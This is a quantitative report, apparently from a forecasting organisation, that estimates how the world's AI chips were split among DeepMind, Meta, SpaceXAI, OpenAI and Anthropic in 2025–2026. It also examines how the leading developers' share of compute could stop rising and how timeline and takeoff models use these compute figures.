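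| Part already running | 69% | 55–88% |
| Working fleet (million H100e) | 3.42 | 2.62–4.55 |
| Part of the fleet that serves Google Cloud | 50% | 45–55% |
| DeepMind's part of the Cloud half | 35% | 20–61% |
| DeepMind's part of the other half | 57% | 40–81% |
| DeepMind's computing power (million H100e) | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |

With the median values, DeepMind gets 46% of the working fleet:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

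Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's computing power for machine learning went to Cloud in 2025, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. Cloud rents chips to outside customers and sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. Epoch AI counts the chips that run Gemini for these businesses as DeepMind's. It thinks they came to less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic probably used less than that to serve all its customers, and Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic does.

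The evidence on the other half is weaker. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, most of it probably for DeepMind's research. OpenAI's research and development expenses that year were about $19 billion, so DeepMind's research was probably on a similar scale. Google's computing power is also cheaper, at under $1 per H100e-hour by Epoch AI's estimate, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If half of the Alphabet-level spending at the end of 2025 went on computing, that money would have paid for at least 1 million H100e of research computing.

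The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure for DeepMind's training, about 40% of Google's computing power, which would be 1.4 million H100e. That is hard to believe, because it would leave only a tenth of Google's fleet for everything else outside Cloud, including advertising, search and the consumer version of Gemini.

About 1 million H100e is therefore a reasonable guess for DeepMind's research compute, close to OpenAI's 0.87 to 1.05 million. This is slightly more than the table allows, because DeepMind's part of the non-Cloud half is 0.97 million H100e and also has to cover consumer Gemini. Either DeepMind has more than 57% of that half, or its research compute is below 1 million.

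DeepMind used about 10% of the working stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. If in autumn 2026 it still gets 46% of Google's chips, and Google still owns about 22% of the world's, its share is also about 10%.

### Meta's recommendation systems

Meta has no cloud business to supply, but it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These systems now use the same general type of large model as chatbots, and they support an advertising business that earns over $200 billion a year.

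Epoch AI estimates that 1.72 million of Meta's 2.31 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and that Meta's AI laboratory had about 52% of the running H100e. A small amount of rented computing power brings the laboratory's total to about 1 million H100e, with a range of 0.6 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI describes its figure for the split as rough. Commentators guessed in mid-2025 that recommendations took 50–60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips added that year to the laboratory. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital expenditure that year would support its "core business", which includes recommendations. But the core business also needs things other than AI chips, so recommendations could still get less than half of the AI spending. For example, if 30% of capital expenditure went to the core business's non-AI needs and the other 70% went to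 AI, recommendations could take 21% of the total and the core business would have a majority, at 51%. Recommendations would then get only 30% of the AI spending (21 ÷ 70).

Meta's laboratory has probably gained computing power since then. In 2025 Meta hired many leading researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". It also signed contracts to rent chips from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, together worth about $7–8 billion a year. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, $7.5 billion a year pays for about 640,000 H100e. Almost none of this capacity was running at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's accounts imply that Meta was still paying at most a third of the full rate in early 2026. Once all four contracts are running, they could raise the laboratory's computing power by more than half without Meta taking any chips from its recommendation systems.

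### SpaceX and its tenants

SpaceX, which bought xAI, is easier to measure because nearly all its chips are at two sites near Memphis. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and Colossus 2 about 278,000. Including some rented capacity, SpaceXAI had 615,000 to 635,000 H100e, about 4% of the world's working stock. At that time, no other company was using either site.

The fleet has roughly tripled since then. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gives a planned total of 1.44 million chips after that addition, which implies that SpaceX had about 780,000 in September. If all but 200,000 of those were Blackwells, the fleet amounted to about 1.65 million H100e. This fits the 1.7 gigawatts of capacity reported for the end of that month (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand*, 2026).

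But SpaceX now rents much of this fleet to competitors. From October 2026, Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e:

$920 million ÷ (730 hours × 280,000) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

If the other tenants pay the same price, their rents imply this division in October:

| User | Computing power (million H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.5 | About $5 billion of rent in the third quarter |
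| Google | 0.28 | 110,000 Blackwell chips |
| Reflection AI, a startup | 0.05 | $150 million a month |
| SpaceXAI | 0.8 | The remainder |

SpaceXAI would then have only slightly more computing power than at the end of 2025, although its parent has three times as much. SpaceXAI's share of the working stock would have fallen from 4% to about 2.5%. Dean did not forecast this because he assumed that xAI would use all its own chips.

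Renting out chips has become SpaceX's main AI business. Its AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). About two thirds of that revenue apparently came from Anthropic. If SpaceX used all its chips for its own laboratory, the laboratory would have about 5% of the world's working stock of AI chips.

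That could change if SpaceX meets its plans. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX is targeting about 13 gigawatts in 2027, with 3.6 gigawatts already under construction. They think the target is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts.

Getting the chips and the money looks harder. At 1,200 to 1,700 H100e per megawatt, 13 gigawatts would need 16 to 22 million H100e, or 22–32% of expected world sales in 2027. At the roughly $45 billion per gigawatt that lenders financed for Anthropic's TPU data centers, 13 gigawatts would cost nearly $600 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) cites forecasts that SpaceX's capital expenditure will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in fiscal 2028. The 2028 figure would pay for about 4 gigawatts a year, though SpaceX could add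 more if customers or outside investors bought the chips.

### If Google gave DeepMind every chip

Google could raise DeepMind's usage share without buying more chips, by giving it more of the chips Google already has. The upper bound is Google's whole working fleet, which at the end of 2025 was 3.42 million H100e, or 21% of the world's working stock. DeepMind had 10% at that time. The upper bound rises to 25% if Google installs chips as fast as the average buyer.

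Epoch AI's median values show where the extra chips would come from:

| Current use | Computing power (million H100e) | DeepMind's usage share if it also had these chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, including Gemini for customers | 1.57 | 10% |
| Google's advertising, search and other internal uses | 0.74 | 14% |
| Outside customers of Google Cloud | 1.11 | 17% |
| Both of these groups | 1.85 | 21% |

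Giving DeepMind the internal chips would raise its share by less than 5 percentage points and could cost Google far more than the chips are worth. Search would still run without them, but worse results and worse-targeted advertisements could reduce its revenue. Search brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, half of Alphabet's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

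Google would gain more computing power and put less revenue at risk by taking chips from its cloud customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. If all of that growth came from AI, Google would lose up to about $15.6 billion of quarterly revenue and $7.5 billion of operating income, minus whatever part comes from Gemini. It would also have to break or renegotiate contracts, including Anthropic's, worth at least $121.3 billion through 2033, and Meta's, worth $10 billion over six years.

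Google needs that income to buy more chips. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter, after capital expenditure of $51.4 billion. Without the $7.5 billion, the shortfall would be nearly $17 billion a quarter. The $84.8 billion Alphabet raised by selling shares in June would cover that for about five quarters, or less if capital expenditure rises by half in 2027, to $300 billion, as Alphabet plans.

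Google could therefore afford a complete switch for perhaps a year. It might accept the cost if it believed that AI was about to speed up its research greatly, so a takeoff model should allow for DeepMind's computing power roughly doubling. In ordinary conditions, a complete switch looks very unlikely. Google is paying SpaceX $4.50 per H100e-hour for extra chips, which it would be unlikely to do if it could easily take its own back from customers.

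Dean expected Google to devote 90% of its chips to advanced AI development by 2027. DeepMind had about 46% at the end of 2025, up from perhaps 44% a year earlier, though the earlier figure is little more than a guess. If Cloud kept its half of the fleet and DeepMind still used 35% of that half, DeepMind would have only 67% of the fleet even after taking over all the chips Google uses internally. To reach 90%, Google would have to give up most of its outside cloud business, which is growing fast.

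Dean's forecast for DeepMind's share of the world's chips may prove more accurate than his forecast that it would have 90% of Google's. He expected Google to own 18% of the world's stock in 2027, which would put DeepMind's share at 16%. Google owns about 22%, so DeepMind would need about 73% of Google's chips to reach 16%, which is still a large increase from 46%.

Meta is closer to Dean's forecast, which was that its AI development would have 6% of the world's chips in 2027, assuming it used 80% of Meta's fleet. By the end of 2025, Meta's laboratory already had about 5% of all chips sold. It reached that share with only about half of the fleet because Meta owns more chips than Dean expected.

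### The five developers together

Adding Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of each year gives the combined share of the five leading developers:

| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | Share of working stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 6% |
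| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 4% |
| Total | 1.47 | 6.15 | 38% |

These shares assume a deployment lag of one quarter. With a lag of two quarters, the combined share would be about 45%. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total was probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33–47% of the working stock with a one-quarter lag. The five therefore probably used less than half of the working stock.

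Their combined share rose from about 31% to 38% during 2025. As a share of all chips sold, which is Dean's measure, it rose from 22% to 31%. Dean put it at 21% at the end of 2024 and expected the five to have more than 60% at the end of 2027.

The other 10 million or so H100e of the working stock had many users, and public evidence covers less than half of it:

| Use at the end of 2025 | Approximate computing power (million H100e) |
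|---|---|
| Meta's recommendation systems and other core business | 0.8 |
| Google's advertising, search and other internal uses | 0.7 |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 0.8 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.2–1.3 |
| Microsoft's servers for OpenAI's models | Up to 0.4 |
| Tesla, mainly for self-driving cars | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 6–7 |

(The Chinese figures assume that 80% of the chips sold were running, as in the world as a whole.)

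Cloud companies probably rent out most of the chips in the last row. Google's cloud customers other than Anthropic use some of them. Anthropic may have rented more than half of the 1.1 million H100e that Google supplied to outsiders, since it had about 0.65 million H100e of TPUs and Nvidia chips from Google and Amazon together. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own AI laboratories, of unknown size. Government-backed projects outside the United States provided another 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and most of the chips for these projects probably belong to local cloud companies.

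Epoch AI has no full breakdown of what these customers do with the chips. It suggests that the users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, and those working on images, video, biology and robotics. Tracing the users is hard because the same chip can pass through several companies. For example, Microsoft provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and it rents some of the capacity it gets from such suppliers to its own customers.

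## When a developer's share can no longer rise

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by renting a larger share of the world's AI chips, and that source of growth has a limit. In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated their joint share at 15–20% and argued that within a few years they could take up the rest, which others now use. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the industry's, so their growth would slow unless the industry's sped up.

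### How fast the headroom runs out

The calculation needs a starting share and two yearly growth factors:

share after t years = starting share × (developer's growth ÷ world growth)^t

In Josh You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them. Their computing power grows 4 times a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, while the world stock grows 3 times. Their share therefore rises by a third each year. It doubles in about 2.4 years, which he rounds to 2.5, and after five years it exceeds 80%:

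20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 ≈ 84%

World growth has since slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that yearly AI chip shipments were growing 2.5-fold a year. If world growth is 2.5-fold rather than 3-fold, the developer's share doubles in under 18 months and passes 80% in three years.

The formula should use the growth of the stock, but 2.5 is the growth of shipments. The error is small. If shipments grow 2.5-fold a year from 32 million H100e in 2026, the stock grows slightly faster than that at first, and the joint share after three years is 77% instead of 82%.

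The result is much more sensitive to the developers' growth. If they slowed to 3.3 times a year while the world grew 2.5 times, the ratio between those rates would return to about 4 ÷ 3, and the developers' share could keep rising for as long as in the original illustration. OpenAI will probably end 2026 with three to four times the computing power it had a year earlier, so the original illustration is probably the more realistic of the two.

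A developer's share also reaches its limit sooner if other developers are growing this fast. The five leading developers together had about 38% of the working stock at the end of 2025. If each of their shares rose by a third every year, they would be using every chip after 3.4 years.

### The share of new chips

These dates are too late, because developers get most of their additional computing power from new chips. Other customers have long contracts for many of the older ones. The share of new chips that the two companies need rises faster than their share of the stock:

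| Year | Share of stock (4× against 3×) | Share of that year's new chips | Share of stock (4× against 2.5×) | Share of that year's new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 82% | 102% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | Over 100% | |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | | |

In the faster case, the two companies would need slightly more than all the new chips in year 3. They could get the rest only by taking over chips that others were already using, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1.

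The supply forecasts for the next few years make the limit more concrete. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic have 10 million H100e between them at the end of 2026, and that world sales are 70 million H100e in 2027 and then grow 1.8 times a year. Ignoring installation time, they would need these shares of each year's sales:

| Year | World sales (million H100e) | Share needed to grow 4× a year | Share needed to grow 3× a year |
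|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 70 | 43% | 29% |
| 2028 | 126 | 95% | 48% |
| 2029 | 227 | Over 100% | 79% |
| 2030 | 408 | | Over 100% |

Fourfold annual growth therefore looks possible in 2027 but close to impossible in 2028. Slowing to threefold growth would delay the limit by about two years.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, reached similar figures partly from contracts the companies had already signed. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, recorded in August 2026, he estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking about 30% of new computing power in 2026 and would take 40–50% in 2027. For 2028 he discussed a share of 70–80%, which he considered very aggressive. His figures are slightly higher than Epoch AI's because he counts the servers on which Amazon runs Anthropic's models for its own customers.

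He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. If the two companies took 45% of the additions in 2027 and 75% in 2028, their capacity would grow from about 11 gigawatts to 86 by the end of 2028. Even if they then got every new chip in 2029, their capacity would only slightly more than double that year, after roughly tripling in 2026.

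### What it would cost to keep growing 4 times a year

Once their share stops rising, the developers can keep growing 4 times a year only if the world stock does too. Josh You estimates that worldwide capital expenditure would then have to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting better value. He does not show the calculation, but his figures for 2025 lead to the same answer. That year the stock tripled while the hyperscalers' spending grew 1.7 times, so:

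4 ÷ (3 ÷ 1.7) ≈ 2.3

This figure is probably too low, because performance per dollar improved unusually fast in 2025. At the long-run rate of improvement he also cites, about 30% a year, spending would have to grow 3.1 times a year (4 ÷ 1.3). At the average rate since 2023, 49% a year, it would have to grow 2.7 times a year.

If spending grew 2.3-fold each year from his starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $12 trillion in 2030, and with 3.1-fold growth it would reach $30 trillion. Since $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's yearly output, these sums are roughly a tenth and a quarter of today's world economy. He concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

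### Competition for the remaining chips

OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to get close to 100% of the world's AI chips between them. Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI laboratory and users in China together had 35–42% of the working stock at the end of 2025, not counting the chips that Google rents to cloud customers. If those users kept that share, OpenAI and Anthropic together could reach only about 60%. In Josh You's illustration, they would reach that level in 3.8 years, compared with 5.6 years to reach 100%.

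Some owners could sell more. SpaceX already rents much of its fleet to competitors, and others may do the same if their own models earn less per chip than Anthropic's. But the large cloud companies have other uses for their chips. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* points out that Microsoft has to divide its computing power between OpenAI, its other cloud customers and its own software. Amazon and Google face similar choices, although as investors they also gain from Anthropic's success. Dylan Patel questions whether Google, Meta and Amazon would be willing to sell enough for the two developers to take 70–80% of new computing power.

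Price is part of the answer. He says that computing power usually costs $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and that almost anyone can make a profit at that price. A company can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download a free model such as China's Kimi, and sell access to it for more than the rent. To outbid such companies for most of the world's new chips, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt a year. At 1,200 H100e per megawatt, that is about $2.40 to $4.80 per H100e-hour. Google already pays SpaceX around $4.50, but for a small amount of capacity that was available immediately.

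Anthropic could afford such prices for some of its chips, but not yet for all of them. Dylan Patel estimates that it has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt that serves customers. He also estimates that a typical leading developer uses 40% of its computing power to serve customers. If that is true of Anthropic, it earns about $20 million a year per megawatt overall, and a rent of $25 million per megawatt on the whole fleet would exceed its revenue. Long contracts at older prices protect it for now, and Patel expects most computing power to cost under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. Cloud companies usually need a signed customer before they can borrow money to build, which weakens their bargaining position, but Meta and SpaceX can build first and decide later whether to use the chips or sell access at a high price.

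By May 2026, rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year, and Josh You thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Higher rents make it more expensive for developers to increase their share, so their spending can keep growing quickly after growth in their computing power slows. They may be able to pass some of the cost on to customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones.

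The developers can outbid others for chips only while they can sell better models than their competitors. In August, Dylan Patel said OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models for safety reasons, which could let competitors catch up and reduce what the two earn per megawatt. If governments restricted releases for long, the two companies' share might stop rising well before they ran out of chips to rent.

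A developer's own budget could have the same effect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted OpenAI's internal spending forecast into computing power, assuming that performance per dollar kept improving at its past rate. In their projection, OpenAI's computing power grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. OpenAI's larger spending plan of July 2026 also implies that its share will hardly rise after 2026. OpenAI could raise its plans again, as it has before, but they show that growth could slow even if the two companies have not rented every available chip.

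### Whether AI revenue could pay for faster production

The best argument against a slowdown is that AI could earn enough to pay for much more production. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for computing power, which leads to better AI.

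If that revenue kept tripling each year, it would grow faster than capital expenditure, which would have to grow 2.3 times a year. But revenue would be only about $0.3 trillion in August 2027, against $1 trillion of spending. It would not catch up until around the end of 2031, when both would be about $37 trillion a year, or a third of today's world economy. Until then, other companies and investors would have to pay for most of the spending. You and Bye also consider it possible that the surge in 2026 was temporary and caused by coding agents becoming good enough for wide use.

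Investors have been willing to lend so far. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the $35 billion loan for Anthropic's TPUs as the first deal in a program meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers through 2028. That capacity is about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic would add in 2027 and 2028, based on Dylan Patel's figures.

Spending also takes a long time to increase chip production. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), estimated that $6 billion spent on chip factories adds capacity for a gigawatt of chips a year, and that each gigawatt can earn an AI developer about $100 billion a year. He asked why such a large return would not speed up expansion much more. Dylan Patel answered that the suppliers furthest up the supply chain are slow to believe in the demand. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's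 EUV machines, had only recently accepted that it would need to supply mirrors for about 100 machines a year by 2030. Dylan Patel did not expect AI developers to pay for expansion there before 2029, because they and the rest of the industry would still be short of capital.

His explanation is convincing for the next two or three years, since production in 2028 depends mostly on factories and machines that companies have already ordered. It is weaker for 2030 and later. If AI revenue is still tripling in 2028, suppliers will have the evidence and the money to expand faster. Data centers could be a problem sooner. SemiAnalysis warned in November that a long freeze on permits in Texas could hold back American construction in 2028.

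### Growth after the share stops rising

Josh You does not expect AI progress to hit a "wall" when a developer's share can no longer rise. The stock of AI computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stayed flat, and each year's chips would be better. Suppose the stock has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, spending then stays flat, and performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. If no chips retire, the stock still grows by a factor of 1.8 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The computing power of a developer with a constant share would grow at the same rates.

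A developer could make its research compute grow faster for a while by using less of its compute to serve customers. Dylan Patel expects this shift because he thinks the leading developers will come to value progress in AI research above extra sales. Raising the fraction of compute used for research from 60% to 80% would give a one-time increase of a third in research compute.

One developer could also keep gaining share at the other's expense after their joint share had stopped rising. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 30% of the world's chips and one raised its share to 40% within a year, it would grow a third faster than the industry that year. The other would fall to 20%, but it would still end the year with 1.2 times as much computing power as before if the world stock grew 1.8 times.

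## How timeline and takeoff models use these numbers

To use a developer's computing power to predict when AI will reach a given level of capability, forecasters need a model of how computing power makes AI more capable. Many current models build on the one Davidson (2023) used to study takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

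His model tracks effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips:

effective compute = computing power × software efficiency

If developers learn to train an equally good model with half as many operations, software efficiency doubles, and so does the effective compute of every chip they own. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks. Some of those tasks are part of AI research, so AI starts to improve its own software and chips, which raises effective compute further. Davidson estimated that takeoff would last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

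His median estimate of the training needed for full automation was 10³⁶ operations, about 250 million times the size of the Agent-1 training run in AI 2027. If chips grew 2.2-fold a year, they would take almost 25 years to close that gap alone, so most of the progress has to come from software.

The forecast is still sensitive to the compute figures. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally predicted full automation in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and with updated inputs the model predicts full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

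### Where chips, share and research fraction enter

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole world economy. Each year, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to spend on chips, on hardware research and on software research, and how to divide the chips between training AI and running it. The stock of chips follows from the spending:

change in stock = new chips − 30% of the existing stock

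The model's default settings start with the world spending $200 billion a year on computing, with each dollar buying enough hardware for 10¹⁸ operations a year. At that price, $200 billion would buy about 6 million H100s, close to the 5 million H100e that chipmakers sold in 2024.

But the price rises steeply when the planner buys quickly. *GATE* has no separate limits for wafers, packaging or memory, and represents all of them with one formula. With its default values, the formula is:

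price relative to normal = [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x

Here x is the year's new chips divided by the existing stock. Under this formula, chips cost 1.3 times the normal price when the year's new chips equal a tenth of the existing stock, and ten times the normal price when they equal all of it. This looks much too strict. In 2025 the stock tripled, yet buyers got nearly twice as much performance per dollar as the year before. Rapid growth does push prices up, as the 2026 memory shortage has shown, but by far less than the formula implies.

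The model has no usage share, because the planner controls every chip in the world. It has no true research fraction either. Training uses chips, but software research uses only money, starting at $5 billion a year, and it has strongly diminishing returns:

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ spending^0.14 ÷ efficiency^0.32

In *GATE*, doubling the combined spending on researchers' pay and experiments speeds up software progress by only 10%. Because the formula doesn't separate the two, a shortage of chips for experiments cannot slow software progress. This makes *GATE* more useful for studying economic growth than for forecasting what one company could do in a year. With its median settings, it predicts full automation in 2034.

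The AI Futures Project models a single company, the leading AI developer. The forecaster supplies a yearly series for that company's computing power, so the world stock and the company's share enter the model only as their product. The model then divides the company's chips between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed percentages. A better rule is hard to define, because a company that wanted the best possible model at the end of the year would run only experiments at first and then switch every chip to training, which no real company does.

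The AI Futures Project said in its summer 2026 update that it had not revised these inputs since December 2025. Its latest forecasts therefore leave out the strong chip sales and larger spending plans of 2026.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, takes a similar approach with fewer parameters. It also treats computing power and human labor as inputs that the forecaster supplies. Neither model corrects errors in the forecast of chip production or a developer's share of those chips, so any such error carries through to the result.

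### Running experiments and running AI researchers

Once AI can do research, a developer needs research chips to run experiments and to run the AI researchers that design and interpret them.

The supply of AI researchers can grow at a very different speed from the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the scale of its best models. A software improvement that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher doubles the number of researchers on the same chips. It doesn't increase the number of these large experiments, because it also makes the developer's best models more advanced. During a takeoff, the supply of AI researchers could therefore grow enormously within months, while growth in the number of large experiments would depend on new chips.

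How much this matters depends on how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high value means that one input can easily replace the other, and a value near zero means that neither is much use without more of the other. A standard formula, here with equal weights for the two inputs, is:

research effort = (½ × experiment compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

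Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* offers a convenient test case. It imagines AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labor. If experiment compute stays the same, the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 900 times the labor | Research effort with unlimited labor |
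|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 300× | Unlimited |
| 1 | 30× | Unlimited |
| 0.87 | 13× | 88× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

A model that treats research labor and compute as poor substitutes predicts a slower takeoff because adding AI researchers soon stops helping. At an elasticity of 0.5, 900 times the labor only doubles research effort, and further speedup requires more chips.

The AI Futures Project's median value is about 0.87. Its model also gives both inputs diminishing returns, so ten times the experiment compute counts as only 4.5 times as much. If the developer's chips grew by a factor of 2.2 in a year, this input would therefore grow by a factor of only about 1.7. The project is very unsure how much unlimited coding labor could speed up research, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times. That covers nearly the whole range from a hard bottleneck to no practical bottleneck.

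Even a hard bottleneck on coding doesn't rule out a fast takeoff in this model, because AI can also get better at choosing experiments. The project calls this skill research taste, and the model multiplies it by the output of experiments:

research effort = research taste × experiment output

A developer with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same chips. The AI Futures Project finds that the fastest takeoffs usually come from a feedback loop in which better AI has better taste and so improves itself faster. In its median case, this loop is too weak to sustain itself. If taste alone improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In the project's earlier model, published with AI 2027, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

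If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take 22 months in the newer model's median case and about 8 months in the older one. But doublings still get faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations. In the slowest simulations, self-improvement stalls before AI becomes superintelligent, and further progress needs more computing power.

In the summer of 2026, the project began to simulate the leading developer's training runs explicitly. Better software does little for the next model until the developer has trained it, which takes time and chips. Including training runs made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

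### Whether experiments would hold back self-improving AI

The dispute is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without any additional chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this could happen. Part of the answer is the return to research, r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Their conditions can be written as:

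| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labor's weight in research > 1 |
| Below 1 | New ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers.

Published values of r are close enough to 1 that whether an explosion occurs can depend on the elasticity. *GATE* uses 1.25, based on studies of fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Whitfill and colleagues use about 0.95 for OpenAI, with a weight of 0.67 for labor. If the elasticity is above 1, an r of 1.25 would allow an explosion, while 0.95 would fall just short. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r must be multiplied by the labor weight, which gives 0.84 and 0.64, so neither value is high enough for an explosion.

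The case for a bottleneck is that researchers have to test their ideas, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. As the best models grow, useful tests need more computing power. A million AI researchers with a few chips each could produce far more ideas than they could test.

Skeptics of the bottleneck reply that better researchers need fewer tests because they can design experiments more carefully, discard bad ideas earlier and use small models to predict how large ones will behave. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable enough, a developer can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale test.

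Human researchers already use small experiments, so these don't settle the argument. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. It would matter only if AI kept getting better at extrapolating as it improved. Research taste in the AI Futures Project's model is partly this kind of skill, which is why the model can produce an explosion even with an elasticity below 1.

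Whitfill and Wu also looked at what AI companies have bought, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per researcher, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes.

They did respond that way, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58. But experiments near the frontier, at close to the scale of the best models, did not get cheaper, because those models grew so quickly. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate supports an explosion, while the second implies that additional researchers would achieve almost nothing.

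The second estimate is the weaker of the two. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of experiment compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly one to three, and they applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so the data can hardly show how companies would respond to being able to run more. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

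The first estimate has a different problem. Adding the size of the best models to the analysis completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The near-frontier version therefore probably captures something real, even though its number is unreliable.

A value slightly below 1, like the AI Futures Project's, is a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence can't rule out values that lead to very different takeoffs. More recent theory doesn't necessarily help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labor can replace human labor, but it deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its results apply only if those shortages don't matter.

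### What slower compute growth does to forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how a slowdown would affect AI progress. They forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

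Their model assumes that:

- The time horizon depends only on effective compute.
- Software improves as developers spend more computing power on experiments, and the number of researchers makes no difference.
- Experiments and training each take a constant part of research compute.

Research compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, so these assumptions lead to a simple rule:

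growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so quadrupling each year counts as growing twice as fast as doubling each year. The constant c is about 0.9 based on their estimates. If the growth rate of research compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

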